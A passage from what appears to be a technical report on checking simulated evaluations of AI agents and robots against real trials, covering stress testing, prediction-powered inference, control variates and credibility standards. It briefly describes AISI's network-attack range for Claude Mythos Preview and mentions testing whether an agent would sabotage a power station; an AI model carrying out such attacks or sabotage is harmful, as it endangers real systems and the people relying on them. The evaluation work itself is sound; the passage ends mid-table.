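The forecasting method extends a test to situations that the test could have sampled but didn't. Jones and colleagues assume that the later requests come from the same source as the earlier ones, and they never forecast for a set more than 1,000 times as large as the earlier set. They point out that attackers may adapt to the model and users may put it to new uses. If either happens, the forecast would be for the wrong set of requests.

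### Searching for failures

To know what to repair, the retailer needs examples of failures, which a forecast doesn't provide. A search can find them much faster than random sampling. In adaptive stress testing, a program chooses what happens around the tested system and learns from each simulated run how to make the system fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a simulator that returns only how likely the chosen events were and whether a failure occurred, so the program doesn't need to know how the tested system works.

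In almost any setting, a sufficiently strange series of events will cause a failure, so the program gets more reward for likely events. If $x_t$ is the event it chooses at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the current state, its total reward for a run is

$$\sum_t \ln P(x_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the system fails}\\ -d & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus for a failure, and $d$ measures how far the run was from failing. The penalty $-d$ guides the search towards near misses before it has found any failure.

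*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search program chose how the pilots flew when they were not following such an instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In one of them, a pilot took five seconds to react to an instruction to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft.

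The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the program then looked for the pilots' worst moves. Lee and colleagues take failure rates from separate simulations that did not use a search. In one set of almost six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 0.0174% with a version of ACAS X and 0.0218% with the older system it was to replace. The search found failures about 1,000 times as often as they occurred in that set.

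A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a system is safe. Lee and colleagues' program found no near collision in the other 82 encounters, but they can't tell whether none was possible or the program missed it. The simulated sensors were also free of noise, so the search could not find any failure caused by a bad measurement.

The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and the older system in parallel simulators and rewarded the program for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The retailer could likewise look for customers whom the new refund agent handles worse than the old one.

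*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted the method to cars. It replaced the search algorithm from the aircraft tests with a neural network, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computing. It leaves more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to future work, so a failure it finds may depend on a pedestrian moving in a way no real person would. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises the general problem that scenarios which cause failures in simulation may never happen on a road.

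A search for failures, like training, tends to exploit a simulator's mistakes, so evaluators have to check whether the failures it finds also occur in the target system. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to choose test cases, then ran them with a real autonomous vehicle on a test track. The paper concludes that simulation can be effective at finding cases worth running on the track.

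The retailer could connect the agent to the real refund tool through a test account and have an employee send it the same messages. If the agent again pays a forbidden refund, the failure is real. To estimate how often the failure will happen, the retailer still has to find out how many customers write such messages.

### What AISI's network range leaves out

AISI's range "The Last Ones", where two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview gave different results, leaves out situations that occur in real networks. AISI states that its ranges have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that real networks often have. The model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. In its later report on the pace of progress, AISI adds that the networks are small and that the model starts with access to them.

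AISI therefore says that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. AISI can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The later report also gives no conclusion about how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

Even 1,000 more attempts on the range would not fill this gap. Suppose a model could complete all 32 steps every time, but real defenders had a 5% chance of stopping it at each step. The model would then complete only about 19% of its attacks. Testers cannot learn from the range whether the true chance is close to 5%. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack.

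AISI has also had several models look for weaknesses in its own platform. It reports that exploiting one fault they found took five steps, and that a routine review would probably have missed it. This is evidence about a system that people use, but exploiting a fault while defenders respond is a different task from finding one.

### Writing down what a test covers

AISI's list of omissions lets readers judge how far the result applies. Makers of automated vehicles similarly define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to drive itself. The domain might include motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h and exclude snow. Evaluators can then check whether the tests cover every condition in the domain.

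*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) distinguishes four levels of description for test scenarios, which it traces to the PEGASUS research project. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". An abstract scenario expresses this in a formal language that a computer can process. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres, and a concrete scenario sets every value, such as a gap of 12 metres at 90 km/h.

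A claim of full coverage can refer to individual values or to combinations of them. Suppose an evaluator lists six conditions with four possible values each. Four well-chosen concrete scenarios are enough to include every value once, but there are 4,096 combinations. A vehicle that copes with rain and darkness separately may still fail when they occur together.

The retailer could write a similar list for its refund agent:

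| Condition | What the agent will handle | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the order | Up to two years | Up to 60 days |
| Repeated demands after a refusal | Any number | At most two |
| Payment system | Sometimes answers late | Always answers at once |
| Language | English | English |

The first three rows each show a gap. The retailer can either extend the simulator to cover the gap or narrow the agent's job, for instance by passing all orders older than 60 days to an employee.

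Such a list doesn't give a failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that testers of automated vehicles still have no settled way to decide when to stop or to estimate the remaining risk. They propose models based on the probability of failure per scenario. If scenario $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of real use and the system fails in it with probability $p_k$, the total failure rate is

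$$p=\sum_k f_kp_k+f_0p_0,$$

where $f_0$ is the share of real use that fits no scenario on the list, and $p_0$ is the failure rate there. Suppose the refund agent never fails in any listed scenario, but 2% of real conversations fit none of them. The overall rate of wrongful refunds could then be anything up to 2%.

The retailer can estimate $f_0$ before release by having someone sort a random sample of old conversations into the listed scenarios and calculate the share that fit none of them. It can repeat this with the new agent's conversations after release. If the share rises from 2% to 10%, customers have begun to use the agent in ways the test did not include.

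## Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

Sorting conversations into scenarios shows how much of real use a test covers, but not how wrong its results are. To measure the error, the retailer can let the new agent handle a small random sample of real requests and repeat them in simulation. It can then adjust the simulated result by the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes.

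Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for researchers who have many machine-learning predictions but few verified results. For example, an astronomer may have a program's classification of every galaxy in a survey but a person's classification of only a few. For averages, the formula is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. In a simulated test, the simulated result takes the place of the prediction.

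### The correction step by step

Suppose the retailer wants to know what share of refund requests its new agent handles correctly. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. The retailer runs a pilot with 100 randomly chosen real requests, while employees stand by to reverse any wrong payment. The agent handles 72 of them correctly.
2. It rebuilds each of the 100 requests in simulation, with the same order and the same opening message. The agent handles 81 of them correctly.
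3. It subtracts the simulated result from the real one in each pair. The average difference is −9 percentage points.
4. It simulates 2,000 more requests from the same population. The agent handles 80% of them correctly.
5. It adds the average difference to this figure and gets 71%.

If $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the real and simulated results of paired case $i$, and $\tilde f_j$ is the result of extra simulation $j$, the estimate is

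$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The extra simulations have an expected average of $q$, the simulated rate, and the differences have an expected average of $p-q$. Their sum therefore has an expected value of $p$, the real rate, however bad the simulator is. Pooling the 100 real and 2,000 simulated results instead would give 79.6% and leave most of the bias.

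Both averages contain random error, so the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the differences and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the simulated results. To calculate the first of these, the retailer has to compare the pairs one by one. Suppose the agent succeeded both times in 69 pairs, only with the real customer in 3, only with the simulated one in 12, and neither time in 16. The variance of the differences is then 0.142, compared with 0.202 for the real results. The 95% margin of error is 7.6 points, while the 100 real requests alone would give 8.8. Matching the smaller margin without simulation would take about 134 real requests.

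### When the correction makes the estimate more precise

With plenty of simulations, the correction improves precision only if the differences vary less than the real results do, that is, if $\sigma^2_{Y-f}<\sigma^2_Y$. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation between real and simulated results of the same case, this becomes

$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}.$$

If real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation has to exceed one half.

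A constant bias in the simulator does not affect the corrected average. If simulated customers always rate the agent exactly 20 points lower than real ones would on a scale from 0 to 100, the differences have no variance, and one pair of real and simulated ratings is enough to correct the simulated average.

A simulator with the right average can still be useless. Suppose the agent succeeds in 70% of both real and simulated conversations, but whether it fails on a request in simulation is unrelated to whether it fails on the same request in reality. The variance of the differences is then 0.42, twice that of the real results, so using the simulator would make the confidence interval about 41% wider than using the real results alone.

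Even a perfect simulator can fail this condition if the retailer simulates each request only once. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on half of the requests and a 50% chance on the rest, and the simulator reproduces both chances exactly. One real and one simulated run of the same request will often end differently by luck. The variance of the differences is 0.34, above the 0.21 for the real results. If the retailer averages many simulated runs of each request, the variance falls to 0.17, and the method can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to 19%.

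### SureSim's robot trials

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm and called their version SureSim. The first policy they tested had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. To see how well it handled other objects, they collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and placed each at five positions on a real table. Each attempt was scored from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success), and an object's real score was the average of its five attempts.

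The simulated score was an average over 20 runs of the policy around each of the five positions, which reduced the effect of luck. The 3D model of each object was generated from a single photograph. The simulation also included up to 700 objects from a public library that had no real counterpart in the test.

They then drew 60 of the real objects at random, calculated a 90% confidence interval, and repeated this 100 times. The intervals from real trials alone had an average width of 0.187. Adding the 700 extra simulations reduced the average to 0.16. Getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would take about 80 objects, so the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%.

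The other two tests used π0, a general-purpose policy that Badithela and colleagues had trained further on seven objects. Each trial used one object at one position.

| Test with 60 pairs | Correlation | Real average | Simulated average, same cases | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
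| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The simulator saved the most real trials in the first test, although its average was almost a quarter too low. In the third test its average was only about five points off, but the differences between simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores. The third test differed from the second only in leaving out the fourth position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. The simulator evidently distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it could not predict the few failures at the easy ones.

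The variances in the first two rows would allow savings of about 48% and 35% with very large samples and unlimited simulation. SureSim saved less, partly because its intervals have to be wider to be valid for any number of trials while assuming only that scores lie between fixed limits.

The second test also shows how the choice of extra cases can shift the estimate. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.820 on the real objects but 0.772 on the library's objects. Adding the average difference of 0.005 between real and simulated results to the second figure gives about 0.78, but the robot averaged 0.825 in reality. The library's objects were apparently harder, but the method assumes that both sets come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, and that they had to treat their 120 objects as an approximation.

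*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) checked corrected estimates against a larger number of real runs on a task in which a robot arm had to grasp an E-shaped object. The paper estimated the success rates of two policies, π0.5 and π0, three times each, using 20 new pairs of real and simulated trials each time and 1,000 extra simulations per policy. For π0.5, the real trials alone gave 75, 55 and 75%, while the corrected estimates were 70, 66 and 71%. The success rate in 300 separate real runs was 65%. Correction reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0.

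Three estimates are too few to measure that reduction well. The corrected estimates were also no closer to the 300-run result on average. For π0.5, they averaged 69.0%, compared with 68.3% from the real trials alone. But they were more consistent, which matters to a developer who can run only one set of 20 trials.

### Why more simulation stops helping

Running more simulations reduces only the second term of the standard error, $\sigma^2_f/N$. The first term, $\sigma^2_{Y-f}/n$, depends on the number of pairs. In the retailer's example, going from 2,000 simulations to infinitely many would reduce the margin of error from 7.6 to 7.4 points. To halve the margin, the retailer would need about four times as many pairs and more simulations.

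SureSim reached this limit quickly. With π0 and four positions, its interval had stopped narrowing by the time about 500 extra simulations were added. Badithela and colleagues also sampled the library repeatedly to get up to 50,000 simulations, but uncertainty in the average difference still limited how narrow the interval could become.

Too few simulations can make the estimate worse. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* tested its own reconstruction of SureSim on a walking robot. With 30 pairs and 20 extra simulations, the reconstruction was less accurate than the average of the real trials. With 3,200 extra simulations, it was more accurate. This agrees with the formula, because an average of 20 simulated results has more random error than an average of 30 real ones if both vary equally. The paper cautions that it did not tune its reconstruction much, and that SureSim's main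 strength is its valid intervals.

### Control variates

The retailer can also give the simulator less weight when it predicts badly. The method of control variates multiplies every simulated result by a number $\beta$:

$$\hat p_\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\beta f_i)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j.$$

With $\beta=1$, this is the earlier formula, and with $\beta=0$, it is the average of the real trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best choice of $\beta$ gives a variance of

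$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right).$$

With unlimited simulation, the share of real trials saved is therefore $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, 0.5 saves 25%, 0.7 saves 49% and 0.9 saves 81%. In the retailer's example, the best weight is about 0.66, and it reduces the margin of error from 7.6 to 7.1 points.

Luo and colleagues tested the method with real driving data. Their simulator reconstructs a recorded drive and can generate new camera images if the simulated car leaves the original path. For 138 drives through intersections, they compared how close the car came to another vehicle in reality and in the reconstruction. The correlation was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated cases reduced the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%. Achieving the same reduction without simulation would have taken 807 real drives.

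With a correlation this high, the number of simulations was the main limit. By the formula, unlimited simulations would have made the 138 pairs worth almost 14,000 real drives. But the distance to the nearest car probably depends a lot on where the other cars were, which the simulator copies from the recording. The correlation could be much lower for an outcome that depends more on the driving system, such as a collision.

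Luo and colleagues found the opposite with a four-legged robot. They measured how accurately it followed speed commands in 200 real trials, each paired with a simulated one. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and control variates reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They describe the benefit as equivalent to 38% more real tests, but this doesn't count the 50 pairs used for training. Based on their reported variances, the 200 pairs gave about the same precision as 212 real trials without simulation.

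The training pairs can also come from other settings. Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of traffic simulation and found that such a model improved the correlation even when they trained it only on other types of traffic scene. This left every pair from the scene of interest available for the estimate.

Control variates can make the retailer overconfident, because it has to estimate both the best weight and the true variance from the same few pairs. If the simulator happens to look more predictive in those pairs than it is, the interval will be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known true average, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 extra simulations. At lower confidence levels, intervals from control variates contained the true average less often than they should have, and this got worse as the number of simulations grew. At 99% confidence they were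 reliable. SureSim's intervals contained the true average at least as often as they should have in all the tests.

Badithela and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, but they explain the failure convincingly. Prediction-powered inference can also use a weight. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a version whose best weight makes the interval at least as narrow as one from real data alone. This guarantee is for large samples, so a retailer with 60 pairs can't rely on it.

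### Language-model agents and learned world models

Evaluators of language models have mainly used such corrections to save human grading, as *CELEUS* does. Correcting for simulated customers requires pairs of whole conversations, and there seem to be no published examples. *Lost in Simulation* has the right kind of data, since people and simulated customers attempted the same tasks. But it compares success rates by level of difficulty, which doesn't show how much the difference varies from one pair of conversations to the next.

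Reports on learned world models often have a similar gap. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six robot policies on the same 90 real sessions and found a correlation of 0.983 between their real and predicted success rates. That correlation is between averages for only six policies, so we can't use it to work out how many real trials the model would save. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) used published averages from real robots, so it had no individual real trials to pair with simulated ones.

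*DreamTrue* (2026) gives an example of errors that cancel. Over 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, its world model overestimated success by only 0.42 points on average. For a single combination, it was off by an average of 7.08 points in one direction or the other. (The "real" results came from RoboTwin, itself a simulator.)

Ariq and Ahmad tested whether matched trials help to choose between policies. They started different policies from the same states, hoping that the world model would make similar errors for each, which would cancel in the comparison. The errors' average correlation was only 0.007 on cheetah-run and 0.090 on walker-walk, and matching changed the standard deviation of the difference between policies by less than 3%. Over 500 steps, the policies soon reached different situations, where the model made different errors.

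The correction method was supposed to halve the number of real episodes needed to choose a policy. It saved no episodes on cheetah-run and about a quarter on walker-walk. With the largest number of real episodes, a method that did not use the world model chose better walker-walk policies. A world model can therefore rank policies well, as this one did, and still save few real trials.

Pairing single steps avoids this divergence. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) resets a physics simulator to each state that the real system passed through, repeats the action and compares the simulated next state with the real one. The retailer could do the same with its simulated refund tool by restoring the order records to their state before each recorded call. This would reveal errors in the simulated tool, though not differences between simulated and real customers.

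### What the real trials must be like

The real trials have to be a random sample of the cases the retailer cares about. If only loyal customers join the pilot, the average difference will correct the simulator for loyal customers but may be wrong for everyone else. Luo and colleagues warn that engineers often collect real data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations. An evaluator who knows how over- or underrepresented each kind of case is can correct for this by weighting the results, as in importance sampling.

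The retailer also has to build the paired and extra simulations in the same way. If it wrote the simulated customer's instructions for each pair after reading the whole real conversation, the pairs would match better, but the 2,000 extra cases have no real conversation to copy. The average difference would then measure the error of a more detailed simulation than the one used for the extra cases. The retailer should also finish adjusting the simulator before it looks at the pairs, because a simulator tuned to reproduce those 100 conversations will look more accurate on them than on others.

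Each new version of the agent also needs its own pairs, because the simulator's error may change with the agent.

### Targets too dangerous to try and failures too rare to see

If a real trial could cause serious harm, evaluators have no real results with which to correct the simulated ones. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent would sabotage a power station can't run even 20 trials on a working one. Trials on a test installation would correct the simulated results only for that installation.

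When failures are rare, a small set of paired trials can miss the simulator's error. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds 0.1% of real customers but only 0.01% of simulated ones. In 100 pairs, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no wrongful refunds, real or simulated. Every difference is then zero, and the formula returns the simulated rate unchanged. If the retailer has run 100,000 extra simulations and seen ten wrongful refunds, it gets an estimate of 0.01% with a margin of error of 0.006 percentage points, although the true rate is ten times higher.

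The margin is wrong because the usual formula estimates zero variation when all 100 differences are identical, even though later differences could vary. An interval valid for small samples would avoid this mistake but would be too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. With no failures in 100 real conversations, the real rate could still be as high as about 3%.

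## Deciding whether a proxy is good enough to act on

Whether a retailer can accept a possible failure rate of up to 3% depends on what the agent will be allowed to do. That uncertainty may not matter if an employee approves every refund before the money goes out, but it matters a lot if the agent will pay thousands of refunds a month on its own. Engineers therefore require more evidence for riskier decisions. A more recent statistical approach is to check how well the proxy predicted the effects of earlier changes.

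### Evidence in proportion to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software calculates correctly, and validation, which compares its results with the real world. According to ASME (2026), a model's credibility should match how heavily a decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. In a new worked example listed in ASME's 2026 catalogue, engineers use a model to find which size of an artificial knee part would do worst in a fatigue test.

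The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends an extended version of this approach to companies that submit simulations of their devices. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is the final guidance, and Pathmanathan (2024) explains its nine steps in a talk of the same title:

1. State a question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The retailer could ask whether fewer than one in 1,000 conversations will end in a wrongful refund.
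2. State the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will contribute.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could do.
4. Choose what evidence to collect about the model.
5. Set a target for each kind of evidence. A scale for the number of test samples might run from one, through several, to enough for a statistical conclusion.
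6. Explain why the planned evidence would be enough if it turns out as expected.
7. Collect it.
8. Decide whether the actual results are enough.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation's results.

The sixth step is a useful safeguard because a company that has already seen its results will be tempted to call them sufficient. For the third step, *Context of Use Table* suggests asking how the decision might change without the model. If the retailer would run the same live trial whatever the simulation showed, the simulation has little influence on the decision.

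A company that can't collect the planned evidence can still use the model for something less risky. Redefining the context of use changes the risk, and therefore the evidence required, according to slides on the IMAG wiki, a site for biomedical modellers. The retailer could use its simulator to choose an agent for a supervised trial instead of using it to approve the agent for release.

FDA's device guidance would not cover a language model that plays patients, because it applies to models built from physics or other known mechanisms. Pathmanathan lists standalone machine-learning models as out of scope. For drugs, FDA published a separate draft guidance in January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It has seven steps and, according to the Digital Medicine Society, defines risk as the device guidance does, by the model's influence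 and the consequences of an error.

Other industries have similar schemes. NASA's standard for models and simulations describes a scale from 0 to 4 for rating factors such as validation and input data quality separately, so that a manager can see which part of the evidence is weak. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles let manufacturers submit simulated tests if they also show that the simulation is credible. Guidelines from UNECE, the UN body that develops international vehicle rules, take the same approach. Both cover what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. V&V 40 differs mainly in that it starts from one decision and bases the targets on that decision's risk.

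prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), an industry white paper, has four levels. The lowest is for showing trends, the next for predicting quantities, and the highest for verifying a product virtually. This resembles the difference between putting agents in the right order and measuring how often they fail.

ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* argues that a model can satisfy the ASME and NASA standards without anyone knowing how large its error is for the decision being made. ESRD sells simulation software, but the objection is fair. The eighth step of FDA's guidance partly addresses it by comparing the predictions with the safety threshold. A large error is acceptable only if the predicted failure rate is far below the limit. But the guidance doesn't set the level of credibility a submission needs, so the company and the regulator still have to judge that case by case.

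### Adequate for one purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues more generally, largely with climate models in mind, that scientists can ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. It makes little sense to ask whether a whole model is true or false, because every model leaves things out and gets some things wrong. Adequacy depends on how closely the model resembles its target, and also on who uses it, how, and in what circumstances. A good match with past data therefore supports using the model only for purposes to which that match is relevant.

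An example from online moderation shows how purposes can differ even when they depend on the same numbers. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, imagine a simulated forum in which 30% of discussions end in severe harassment. With a bot that answers the first rude message, only 8% do. If the bot never makes a discussion worse, the chance that it would have prevented a given case of harassment is

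$$1-\frac{0.08}{0.30}=73\%.$$

If the real rates are half as high, at 15% and 4%, the chance of preventing a given case is still 73%, so a moderator who wants to know whether the bot would have stopped last week's incident gets the right answer. But the bot would prevent harassment in 11% of all discussions, rather than the 22% estimated from the simulation. A company deciding whether the bot is worth its cost would therefore estimate twice the actual benefit.

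Goyal and colleagues call a simulator adequate if both its rates are close to the real ones for the interventions and outcomes of interest. This is a sensible default, but stricter than the moderator needs.

Parker's view is awkward to apply to new AI systems because nobody can directly check whether a simulator is adequate for predicting an agent's first month until that month is over. An evaluator can only check the simulator on earlier cases and argue that the new case is similar enough.

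### Predicting the effects of past changes

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) asks when a company can release a product change based on test scores, without a live A/B test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that the company needs to know whether changes in the test score have predicted changes in real use across its past releases. It isn't enough that a scorer agrees with people or that a benchmark ranks models correctly. Medical statisticians call this predictive relationship trial-level surrogacy. For example, they check across many drug trials whether a drug's effect on a blood test predicts its effect on survival.

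A score can be closely tied to the outcome in every release and still fail this test. Suppose each change to the refund agent affects customer satisfaction only by making replies more detailed. Half of the changes add useful details, so satisfaction rises with the amount of detail. The other half add legal warnings, so satisfaction falls as the amount of detail increases. The score for detail goes up every time, so the increase doesn't predict whether customers will be happier.

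To learn the relation, the company collects the measured effects of its past changes, both on the test score and in live use. Both measurements contain random error, which makes the relation look weaker than it is. If $R^2$ is the true squared correlation between the two effects, the observed one tends towards

$$R^2_{\text{obs}}=\frac{\Omega_S}{\Omega_S+V_S}\cdot\frac{\Omega_Y}{\Omega_Y+V_Y}\cdot R^2.$$

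Here $\Omega_S$ and $\Omega_Y$ are the variances of the true effects on the score and on live use, and $V_S$ and $V_Y$ are the variances of the measurement errors.

Schultzberg gives the example of an invented customer-support agent. Across changes to the agent, the true effects on its test score have a variance of 4 and the measurement error has a variance of 1, so true effects account for 0.8 of the observed variance. In live use both variances are 0.09, so the fraction is 0.5. A true squared correlation of 0.6 therefore appears in the raw data as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a company looking only at that data might abandon a useful test. Since the company knows the standard errors of its experiments, it can subtract the error variances and recover the true relation, at least on average.

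### Ship, test or stop

Suppose a new change raises the test score by $x$ points. The rule in Schultzberg's paper has three outcomes:

- The company ships the change without a live test if the chance that it brings no real improvement is at most $\alpha$, for example 10%.
- It stops the change if the chance of a real improvement is at most $\alpha$.
- Otherwise, it runs a live test.

To calculate these chances, he assumes the true effects follow a normal distribution. The predicted real effect then rises linearly with $x$, and its uncertainty is the same for every $x$. In the example, a gain of 4 points on the test predicts a real gain of about 0.38 points, with a 4% chance of no improvement. A gain of 2 points predicts a real gain of 0.19 points, with a 19% chance of no improvement. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the company ships changes that score at least 2.94 points higher and stops those that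 score at least 3.02 points lower.

Even in this favourable example, most changes still need a live test:

| True squared correlation | Shipped untested | Stopped | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

The rule also requires records of more past changes than most teams have. Schultzberg simulated companies that estimated the relation from their own records and wanted at most 5% of shipped changes to bring no improvement. With 100 past changes, one company in five got a rule that exceeded this limit. With 400, about one in 17 did.

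Pooling different kinds of change is another risk. In one simulation, the squared correlation was 0.72 for prompt changes, 0.02 for model changes, and 0.27 for the two pooled. Suppose a company used the pooled rule to decide which model changes to ship, and wanted at most 5% of those shipped to bring no improvement. The actual share would be 10.6%. The correct rule for model changes would send all of them to a live test.

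Incomplete records can also mislead. Many companies run live tests only on changes that did well in an informal check. In a case Schultzberg describes, the correction then subtracts more variance than the data contain and produces an estimate of perfect correlation, although the true squared correlation is 0.6.

The rule limits how often the company ships a change that brings no improvement, but it doesn't account for how much harm the change does. A change that lowers satisfaction by 0.01 points counts the same as one that pays out thousands of forbidden refunds. For serious failures, the company would need to limit the chance that its loss exceeds a stated amount.

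### The trial on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. Filtering one part of the data left 183 experiments, each comparing two headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

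Both effects were measured quite precisely, so random error would have reduced a true correlation only moderately. After correcting for that error, the squared correlation was still only 0.023. The calculated threshold for shipping a headline was a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so under the rule, every case needed a live test.

This is the right result for a poor proxy, and the proxy was predictably poor, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the article. Schultzberg chose the mismatch to show that a precise score can still predict very little. The rule approved no changes in the trial, so the trial doesn't show that the rule works when it does approve them. His evidence for that comes from simulations, most of which draw their data from the same normal model that the rule assumes. When he broke this assumption by giving one change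 in five a weaker link between score and outcome, 26% of shipped changes brought no improvement, well above the 10% limit.

### A scorer that is less accurate on one version

If a scorer is better than guessing and makes each kind of mistake equally often on two versions of a system, it shrinks the measured difference between them but keeps its direction. The result can reverse if the scorer is less accurate on one version.

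Suppose the old agent handles 63% of requests correctly and the new one 65%. The scorer recognises 90% of the old agent's correct conversations. The new agent writes in an unfamiliar style, so the scorer recognises only 87% of its correct conversations. For both agents, it wrongly passes 5% of the failures. The measured success rates are

$$\text{old: } 0.90\times 0.63+0.05\times 0.37=58.55\%,$$

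$$\text{new: } 0.87\times 0.65+0.05\times 0.35=58.30\%.$$

In Schultzberg's figures, the new agent is 2 points better but scores 0.25 points worse. Schultzberg points out that more test cases only make the wrong answer more precise. One known cause of misleading scores is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so a retailer that switches its agent to the model that also does the scoring may see an improvement that isn't real.

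The remedy is to have people check conversations from both versions and compare the scorer's accuracy on each. To tell 90% accuracy from 87% by two standard errors, they would need to find about 900 correct conversations from each version. Checking fewer still puts a limit on how much the scorer's accuracy could differ between versions. If a difference within that limit could explain the gap between the two versions' scores, the retailer shouldn't treat either as the winner.

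### Random checks after adoption

Once a company trusts a proxy, it stops running live tests on changes with high proxy scores, so it no longer learns whether those scores are right. It runs live tests only on changes with middling scores. High scores can therefore stop predicting live results with little sign of it in the remaining test data.

Schultzberg simulated such a breakdown. After a certain point, changes with large gains on the test stopped bringing matching gains in real use, as happens when developers learn how to raise the test score. The simulated company considered 150 changes per period and shipped about 19 of them without a live test. About six of those (31%) brought no improvement, although the promised limit was 10%. A monitor that used only the remaining live tests detected the problem in 1.7% of the simulated runs.

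The company could instead pick a random 40% of the changes it was about to ship and run live tests on them alongside the release. These checks detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods. A smaller share would also work, but more slowly. The choice has to be random because developers would probably pick the changes they already doubt, and the results would not represent the rest.

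### Asking a language model which errors matter

AI agents now use simulators to design computer systems and have to decide when to trust the results. An evaluator might also ask a language model whether a known flaw in a simulator matters. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 language models make this judgment.

Hwang and colleagues' problems concern groups of computers that run language models for many users. A simulator predicts the speed of four designs and recommends the fastest. They put one flaw into the simulator, for example by giving every pair of processors its own network link when the real links are shared. They then looked for pairs of workloads for which the flawed simulator recommends the same design, but the original simulator recommends that design for only one of the two. The tested model could read the flawed simulator's code and results, but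 nobody told it what had changed.

There were 29 such pairs, and every model attempted each pair three times. The table shows how many of each model's 87 attempts ended in the right choice.

| Model | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong | Both in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
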